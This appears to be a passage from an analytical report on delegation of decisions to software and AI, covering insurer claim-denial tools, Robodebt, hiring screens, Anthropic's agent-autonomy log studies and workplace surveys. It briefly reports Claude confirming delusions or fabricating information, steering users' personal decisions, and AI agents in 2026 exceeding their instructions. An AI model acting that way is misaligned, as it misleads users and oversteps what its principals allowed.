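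The number of mistaken refusals is unknown. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The original refusal carried a medical director's signature, which puts that doctor in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In her term, explained in the Financial Times column, a person in an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

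Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that it speeds up payment for common tests, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review comes after treatment. The last point is fair, since these patients lose money rather than care. The first matters less than it seems, because Cigna used PxDx to make a judgement that the patients' plans reserved for a medical director. In its 2025 answer to a lawsuit, Cigna again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

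Cigna argued in court that its doctors made the decisions because they used its PxDx software. The judge rejected that reading of the plans in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that a promise that a medical director decides doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also thought a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the software. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, applied to a contract.

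The ruling took the patients' allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, so it doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Six patients sued, but Cigna produced evidence that PxDx was never used on the claims of three of them, and those three had no evidence to rebut it. Case reports can be wrong about this because people who are refused something often can't tell whether software was involved, and may wrongly blame it or overlook it.

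On October 30, 2026, the remaining plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna answers that request in January 2027 and the patients reply in March. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

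### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is about subtler influence. The tool estimates how many days of care an elderly patient will need after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. Staff at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, then deal with the patient's nursing home and help determine when the insurer stops paying.

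The complaint about these staff is that they weren't free to disagree with the algorithm. Nobody has reported that they approved refusals in seconds. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts that the health news site STAT found internal documents setting a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a patient with a projected stay of 17 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If managers applied the goal to an average over many patients, a nurse could keep one person longer, but only by discharging others sooner. Either way, a reviewer could read the whole file and still have almost no room to depart from the algorithm's projection.

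Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, by an industry critic, traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 percent error rate" to the complaint in this case. The figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and by the complaint's estimate only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

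Private plans that offer Medicare coverage refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients appealed about 12 percent of the refusals, and the plans overturned more than 80 percent of the refusals that were appealed. Because reversal rates are high across these plans, a high rate doesn't show that an algorithm was involved. The figures suggest that many refusals would be overturned if someone reviewed them again, whether a person or an algorithm made them.

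The change over time is a better indication that the tool made a difference. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) notes that a Senate investigation found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the tool's predictions and how much from the company's efforts to cut costs.

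UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and in the claims that survive in court, the patients say the company broke that promise.

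In March 2026 the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it used the tool, whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, how it rewarded the staff who made recommendations, and what its internal AI review board did. The company doesn't have to disclose the tool's source code or data. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients' motion for class status is due on December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, when nH Predict will have been in use for more than eight years.

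The incentives differ from Cigna's, but both insurers gain when a reviewer follows the software and refuses coverage. The contractors in Medicare's prior-authorization pilot also gain from refusals, because they earn a share of what they save.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused more documented harm than any of these systems have so far, and its central calculation was simple division. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The software divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax office records, by the 26 fortnights in a year. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person appeared to owe money.

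The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a cleaner earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. The yearly total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat the cleaner as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment.

Before Robodebt, officials had used averaging to pick out cases worth investigating, and then asked employers for the actual pay records. Robodebt removed that step and left recipients to prove the software wrong, often with payslips from years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the agency used the average and demanded the money. This raised the level of delegation from a system that advises to one that acts unless somebody, in this case a welfare claimant, reverses it. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to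 as many as 20,000 a week.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income alone was unlawful. The following May it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million, and it later settled a class action. In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that officials had received legal warnings before it began.

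Robodebt is evidence against inferring the pace of delegation from the pace of AI progress. Its software could have run on a 1970s computer. What changed in 2015 and 2016 was that ministers wanted savings and officials stopped checking. Any count that starts with language models would miss the scheme, as it would miss automated mortgage underwriting.

### Workday and the unread application

Hiring software can reject applicants without anyone approving the decision, because an employer who never opens an application has in effect rejected it. If 400 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 20 whom the software ranks highest, the ranking determines the outcome for the other 380, even if the recruiter reads those 20 applications carefully and freely overrides the ranking among them.

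*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the main legal test of such systems. Workday sells personnel software to employers and processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Derek Mobley sued after companies using its software rejected him more than 100 times. According to the complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that nobody read that application, though a fixed rule set by the employer, such as requiring a licence, could reject people just as fast.

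The plaintiffs say that Workday's tools score, sort and rank applicants by patterns in past hiring, which puts older, Black and disabled people at a disadvantage. Workday answers that its tools don't make hiring decisions, assess only job qualifications and leave employers in full control. It adds that not every customer uses the AI features, and Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some employers can switch them on or off.

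The court has found it plausible that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions, which was enough for the case to continue even though Workday is the vendor, not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The claims of disparate impact remain, so the plaintiffs must show that the tools screened out protected groups disproportionately, but not that anyone meant them to. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to sue together, because they had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using the software to score, sort, rank or screen, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). No court has found that the tools had a disparate impact, and no reliable error rate exists.

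The dispute over whether applicants can sue Workday as a group is also about who makes the screening decisions. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for full class status. They contend that products such as HiredScore Spotlight and Candidate Skills Match apply common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In November Workday asked the court to break up the existing group, arguing that the workers can't show that the tools treated them in the same way, according to Hoff's *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

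If the plaintiffs are right, one company's software has taken on part of the same decision at thousands of employers. Workday's account would mean that these employers have each delegated a different amount, and some nothing at all. The best indication of the possible scale is Workday's own warning that notices about the case might have to go to "hundreds of millions" of people (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). That figure counts people who applied through the platform, far more people than AI screened out.

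### How common nominal approval is

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a person's approval can become a formality. Cigna's records come close to proving this, since no doctor can assess a patient in 1.2 seconds. Cases can also show how quickly the change happens. According to the officers, the Israeli army went from building a file on each target to approving names in bulk within about two weeks, and the change required a spot check and an order.

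Case reports can't show how often human approval is nominal, because nobody has a reason to leak or sue when reviewers read the files and catch the software's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 organisations require a person to approve a machine's recommendations, and approval is nominal in 50 of them. If journalists expose five of those, the public sees five failures out of five. It would see the same if approval were nominal in 500 and journalists exposed five.

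Reported cases are also a poor guide to the number of failures, which is certainly higher. For example, Randall Rentsch, one of the two remaining plaintiffs against Cigna, says he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, years after the refusal he is suing over.

Case reports are especially weak evidence about recent change because they can appear years after a system comes into use. PxDx had been running for about a decade before reporters described it, and nH Predict for four years. If language models now draft refusals at insurers or benefits offices and staff approve them unread, much of the evidence may not become public until around 2030. The small number of such cases on record in 2026 is therefore no reason to think the practice is rare. A sudden rise in reports wouldn't prove that it was spreading either, because reporters and lawyers now know what to look for. The 2026 incidents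 in which AI agents exceeded their instructions are a separate problem, because nobody had handed those decisions over to them.

The lawsuits may eventually provide data that the news reports lack. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and UnitedHealth must produce records going back to 2017, before it adopted nH Predict. Experts could use these records to calculate how often staff departed from the software's answer before and after managers set targets, across all claims rather than only those patients contested.

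## What usage logs show about work handed to AI agents

The company that runs an AI agent can continuously log what people ask for, what the agent does, how long it works and whether they stop it. Insurers' records of how staff treated a machine's recommendations are harder to get, because courts have to order insurers to hand them over. Researchers have studied logs from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and from the AI search company Perplexity, and Anthropic has periodically published figures from its own logs since early 2025.

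### How conversations become percentages

To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's researchers mostly don't read the conversations they study. Instead, a Claude model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as whether a person took part in an action, and the researchers count the answers. The percentages therefore depend on how accurately Claude classifies people's use of Claude. Anthropic checks these classifications against human labels or automatic records where it can.

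A log also ends when the session ends. If a caseworker asks Claude to assess a rent claim, the log shows the recommendation but not whether the caseworker pasted it into a refusal letter, phoned the applicant or ignored it.

Anthropic's customers are an unusual group. In 2026 Anthropic surveyed users and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women.

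Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it earns more when customers let agents do more and benefits if regulators think agents are safe. In its main study of agents, it advises against rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may be right, but the friction would also slow down a product Anthropic sells. In its favour, the company has published some unflattering results and ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of its usage data.

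### The longest runs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and lets researchers follow a job from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers built with Anthropic's API, which connects Claude to their software. Anthropic can't reliably group the API actions into jobs, so the study analyzes each one separately.

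The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same.

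Out of 10,000 turns, the ten longest each ran for about 25 minutes or more in the autumn and 45 minutes or more in January, while about 5,000 still ended within 45 seconds. A small group of enthusiasts could have produced the whole increase by giving the agent bigger jobs and leaving it alone. Anthropic treats the longest turns as a sign of where autonomy is heading. This is a forecast that other users will follow the early adopters. That often happens, but the other users' turns had not become longer.

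The rise implies a doubling time of roughly three and a half months. At that pace, the longest runs would have passed six hours by December 2026. But they had already become somewhat shorter between mid-January and mid-February, when the number of Claude Code users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Run length is also a rough measure of delegation. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so its turns get shorter even if the user's role stays the same. Longer runs don't necessarily involve more consequential decisions either, since an agent can delete a customer database in a second or spend an hour running tests without deciding anything that matters.

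Run length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model release, which suggests that better models alone didn't cause the increase. Users may also have come to trust the agent with larger jobs, or the product around the model may have improved. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, citing an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, the five hours are a person's working time and the 45-minute run length is the agent's, so the gap between them doesn't measure unused autonomy.

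### From approving to interrupting

By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can let it proceed without approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Switching to auto-approval moves users from approving actions beforehand to stepping in afterwards, which is the biggest step on the four-level scale.

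Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users were still supervising the agent, but differently. That is plausible for many, though they may also have been doing harder work that needed more input. Only 32 percent of interruptions in a sample of 500,000 supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If the 32 percent holds for experienced users, they supplied missing context or corrections in about 3 percent of turns.

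Like an override rate, that number doesn't show how much of the agent's work anyone checked. Checking all of it soon becomes impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff at the company would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

On the most complex jobs, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses return some decisions to the user, but the agent picks which ones, and nobody has shown that it picks the ones that matter.

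The study compares users with different amounts of experience, so the increase from 20 to over 40 percent does not show that auto-approval doubled over time. It also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been readier to trust an agent from the start. And because newcomers auto-approve less, an influx of them can lower the overall rate even while each user grows more trusting.

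### Risk, reversibility and human involvement

Claude scored the API actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would do no harm if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could do substantial harm. The autonomy score is low when the agent appears to follow explicit instructions and high when it operates independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the scores, so they are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

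The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged each group's scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic can't tell whether any of the trades were real. Hiding code that steals access keys scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests. Few groups of actions combined high risk with high autonomy.

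| Share of API actions | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
| Appeared to have a person involved in some way | 73% |
| Came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| Belonged to software engineering | Nearly 50% |

The share of actions that are irreversible, 0.8 percent or about 8,000 in the sample, is reassuring only if actions are the right unit to count. If an agent reads 99 documents and then emails a refusal to a customer, only one percent of its actions are irreversible, even though every job it does ends with one. The sample adds to this problem because agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents editing files, contribute more actions than agents that finish quickly.

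The 73 percent figure is probably too high as a measure of direct oversight. When Anthropic checked Claude's answers by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was analysing a message that a person had written. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's output later, where Anthropic can't see it. These errors affect the comparison between tasks less than the total. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, so they were less involved in work that is harder to follow.

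Half of the million sampled actions fell outside software, spread across customer service, sales, finance, online retail and other fields, none with more than a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* so overstates the contrast. But software is a poor guide to how quickly agents will spread in those fields, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a lender who lets an agent refuse a loan may never learn that the applicant would have repaid it.

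### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined decisions rather than minutes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed each one to the user or the agent.

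On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. The agent took around ten actions per instruction, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when the agent did most of the planning.

People who knew the subject well delegated more per instruction. Users the classifier rated as experts in their task triggered 12 actions and 3,200 words of output with each instruction, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Experts also succeeded more often. Their situation differs from that of the medical directors at Cigna, who signed what they had no time to read. A user who can specify the rules a program must enforce and spot the cases it gets wrong can delegate much of the typing and keep real authority over the result.

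Still, the split between planning and execution can hide a consequential decision. Suppose a benefits office asks Claude Code to build a calculator for rent claims. The office has decided what to build, but the agent has to choose whether a missing payslip counts as no income or as the same income as last month. A classifier could easily label that choice as execution, one small choice among dozens, although it would affect every applicant who forgets a payslip.

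The 70 and 20 percent are averages over seven months, so they don't show change over time. Over the same period, fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20 percent, and deploying and running software rose from 14 to 21 percent. The estimated freelance price of the average session's work rose by 27 percent. So people were giving the agent a wider range of more valuable jobs, including some that affect live systems. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and the agent would be expected to make the most decisions in them.

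### Chat users and business users

Anthropic's longest series, the Economic Index, began with data from January 2025. It sorts conversations by how the person works with Claude. In automated use, the person hands over a task with little further input, either in a single instruction ("directive" use) or with a few rounds of feedback. In collaborative use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the person learns something, works through a task with Claude, or asks it to check their work.

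Among people who use the chat service Claude.ai, automation rose and then fell back, according to Anthropic (2026):

| Data from | Collaborative | Automated | Directive (part of automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Directive use rose by 12 percentage points in the seven months to the summer of 2025, which looked like a rapid handover, but more than half of that increase had gone three months later. Anthropic concluded that the August peak had overstated the speed of the trend, which still pointed towards automation. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that the collaborative share reached 53 percent in February 2026, which is only three points below where it had started.

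Businesses that connect to Claude through the API automate much more. Anthropic (2025) found automated patterns in 77 percent of their use in August 2025, and automation still dominated in November. The March 2026 edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) recorded a sharp fall in automation, based on data from February. The business figures from before and after the fall probably aren't comparable, and it would be surprising if companies had suddenly taken work back from their software. By then, Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled traffic, and it breaks a coding job into many small requests that the index labels as separate tasks. PPC Land also attributes the fall to how the index classifies workflows.

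Even a consistent series for each group could mislead, because work moves between groups. Coding, for example, has been moving from chat to the API. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks take place in chat, where half are automated, and 20 run through the API, where three quarters are, for a total of 55 automated tasks. If the tasks then split evenly between chat and the API, and automation falls to 45 percent in chat and 70 percent in the API, the total rises to 57.5, so delegation grows overall even though it falls in both groups.

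Two kinds of business API workflow that involve money at least doubled their share between November 2025 and February 2026. One is sales outreach, such as finding and assessing potential customers, and the other is market operations, such as monitoring positions and proposing specific investments. The starting shares are not stated, and a person can still reject a proposed investment.

Experience has opposite effects in the two products, so familiarity with AI doesn't push people towards delegation in general. Chat users who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to simply give Claude an instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. In Claude Code, experienced users auto-approved more often.

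The June 2026 edition helps explain the difference. In it, Anthropic rated how much Claude was left to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than updating the overall split. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, an agent for general office work. About two thirds of that gap arose because people left more to Claude Code on the same kind of task. For a blog post, the median user of chat or Cowork went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the median Claude Code user gave one instruction. Among conversations that used the same class of model, the gap was still 0.26 points. This supports Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision. It also means that delegation can jump when a company releases a new product, even if the model has not improved.

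### Instruction files on GitHub

Lee and colleagues avoid relying on a vendor's logs. For their Agentic Adoption Index, they started from 3.8 million instruction files collected in July 2026 from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and kept about 888,000 that described work in enough detail in English. They then used a language model to turn each description, and each of nearly 18,000 task statements from a US government database of occupations, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The closer two lists are, the more similar the texts. An occupation's score is

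index = Σ wₜ × (average similarity of task t to all the files)

where wₜ is the importance of task t in the occupation, and the weights add up to one.

Computer programmers scored highest of 748 occupations at 0.191, followed by software testers at 0.187 and management analysts at 0.185. Oral surgeons scored lowest at 0.041. The ranking correlates more strongly with what AI can technically do (0.56) than with what people were using Claude for (0.26). Lee and colleagues infer that people configure an agent only where the technology can do the job reliably.

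Scores rise with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with pay in those that require a master's degree or more. The better-paid work in the second group may be too hard to specify in advance, or the professionals who do it may be able to refuse to have it written down. The second explanation would matter for the speed of takeover, because doctors and judges make many consequential decisions and have more power than most workers to keep them. Data from a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations or show a trend.

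A low score is only weak evidence that little of a task has been handed to agents. The formula averages over every file, so it measures how much a task resembles the typical file, which is written by a programmer or someone like one. If insurers published 1,000 files that perfectly matched the task of assessing claims, the task's average would rise by only about 0.001. People in an occupation could therefore hand over one of their main decisions to agents, and the occupation would hardly move in the ranking. Lee and colleagues got similar results from about 53,000 files on a separate marketplace, but they used the same formula.

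### Decisions in private life

People can hand a personal decision, such as whether to leave their husband, to a chatbot without going through a procurement office. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such delegation in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

The paper calls people disempowered when they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. Because researchers can rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. The category closest to delegation is "action distortion potential", in which users hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In one pattern, people asked Claude what to say to a romantic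 interest, and it told them exactly what to write and when to send it. They then came back for the next message, so Claude was in effect deciding for them, though nominally only advising.

Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe action distortion potential was rarer, though above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, but in under 1 percent of those about software. Rates were therefore much higher than average in the conversations where people make personal decisions.

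In 0.018 percent of conversations, users had visibly acted on Claude's output in a way that appeared to go against their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted, and many regretted it at once. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. Their framework doesn't treat delegation itself as disempowerment, for example when someone asks Claude to choose a restaurant and enjoys the meal, so the study doesn't count how many private decisions people hand over.

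Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. The 0.076 percent amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those would be false alarms. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, that measure counts Claude as correct even when it rates a moderate case as severe. Other errors lower the count, since an initial filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

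To measure the trend, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase, though a change in who gives ratings might. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about failed tasks, and personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. Signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs or against their values also increased in the summer of 2025, then declined towards the end of the year.

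Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, except when people had already acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. Those conversations got a thumbs up far less often than average.

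## What firms, managers and workers say they delegate

Unlike a vendor's logs, surveys can cover people who use any company's AI, or none, and can include questions about what they did after a chat ended. Three large surveys have run long enough to show a trend, though none of their headline figures measures decisions. They are the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the polling company Gallup's survey of workers, and the consultancy McKinsey's survey of people at companies around the world.

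### Use of AI at firms and at work

| Survey and question | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Census: firm used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 4.6% (early 2024) | 10% (September 2025), then replaced |
| Census: firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025), 19.8% (May 2026) | 25.0% (reported December 2026) |
| Gallup: worker uses AI in their job at least a few times a year | 21% (spring 2023), 46% (late 2025), 50% (February 2026) | 53% (August 2026) |
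| Gallup: worker uses AI in their job daily | 13% (February 2026) | 16% (August 2026) |
| McKinsey: AI has had some effect on the organisation's operating profit | 39% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

In the Census rows, AI use at firms appears to have grown more than fivefold since early 2024, but part of that increase comes from a change in the survey question. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, which includes bookkeeping and advertising. Between September and November, the share answering yes rose from 10 to 17.3 percent, according to the think tank EIG. Use roughly doubled under the old wording and has since risen by 45 percent under the new one, so the real growth is about threefold. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest figure, 25.0 percent,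 from a Goldman Sachs analysis of the Census data.

Growth under the new wording has sped up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 19.8 percent in early May 2026, up 2.5 points in six months. By early October it had risen another 4.8 points, to 24.6 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Two intervals are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, and later readings will be harder to compare because the question has changed again. On October 19, after an executive order from President Trump, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

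The US Census Bureau's biweekly survey counts a firm as using AI whether it lets software price every insurance policy or had a chatbot draft one advert in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer set of questions that the bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent applied it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent used it only to assist with tasks, not to replace any. AI had reduced employment at only 2 percent of firms. Strategy and business development was the second most common function, and 45 percent of the firms using AI applied it there. Some firms therefore use AI in work close to important choices, but the 45 percent figure doesn't show how much weight managers gave to its output.

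Gallup's figures have risen more steadily, by about ten percentage points a year, with no sign of speeding up. The share of American workers using AI in their jobs was 21 percent in the second quarter of 2023, according to TechDefused's *Half of American workers now use AI on the job, Gallup finds* (2026), and 53 percent in August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These figures include people who use AI only a few times a year, for example to polish emails. Daily use is a better sign that people depend on AI, and it is also rising, from the 13 percent that Kemp (2026) reported for February in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. But among employees whose organisations have brought in AI, only 14 percent strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there.

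Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Thirty-seven percent said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39 percent in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025). Over the same year, the share of respondents who said their organisation was scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent at large organisations and stayed at 22 percent at smaller ones. So delegation can grow even when the share reporting a profit contribution doesn't. An insurer could let agents refuse claims and spend the savings on computing power, or its agents could be doing work too minor to affect profits.

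### What managers say about their decisions

Survey questions about particular tasks come closer to measuring delegation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they regularly did and which of those they had used generative AI to help with. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI's help by at least half of the people who perform them. The question doesn't separate assistance from delegation, because "help with" could mean checking the spelling of a refusal letter or deciding whether to refuse.

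ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports a survey by the software company Confluent in which 62 percent of British business leaders said they use AI to make most of their decisions. Twenty-seven percent said they use it for hiring and firing, which could mean anything from having AI write a job advert to having it choose whom to dismiss, and 25 percent said they use it for managing people. Seventy percent said they second-guess themselves when AI disagrees with them. That could be a symptom of automation bias, but a sensible person would also reconsider when a competent adviser disagreed.

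The 62 percent looks high given how little time executives spend using AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. That is enough time to ask a chatbot 45 questions at two minutes each, so both surveys could be right. In that case, most of the decisions involved only a brief exchange with AI. Leaders may have treated the answer as a quick second opinion or adopted it without much thought, and only the latter would give AI real authority. Nine in ten of the executives in the four-country survey saw no effect from AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

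### How far agents run before a person intervenes

The people who build AI agents know more than most managers about how much the agents may do alone. Between April and November 2025, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems already in production or in pilots, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 systems with data on human intervention, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent for fewer than five.

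The teams had mostly chosen these limits. Longer runs were less predictable, and reliability was the developers' biggest problem. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and the agent could make choices only within each task. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them. Others proposed a repair that an engineer then carried out, which puts them at the level where the system proposes and a person must approve.

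Still, a consequential decision can take only a few steps. One agent in the study helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order, and completes each task by itself. Its developers may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. A second model rates how confident it is in each output. Experts check the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest, much as physicians do in the last stage of Utah's acne pilot.

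The study also found that 74 percent of systems rely on people to judge whether outputs are correct. This could mean that an expert reads every output or only a sample. The percentage is based on only 31 answers, so it represents about 23 systems.

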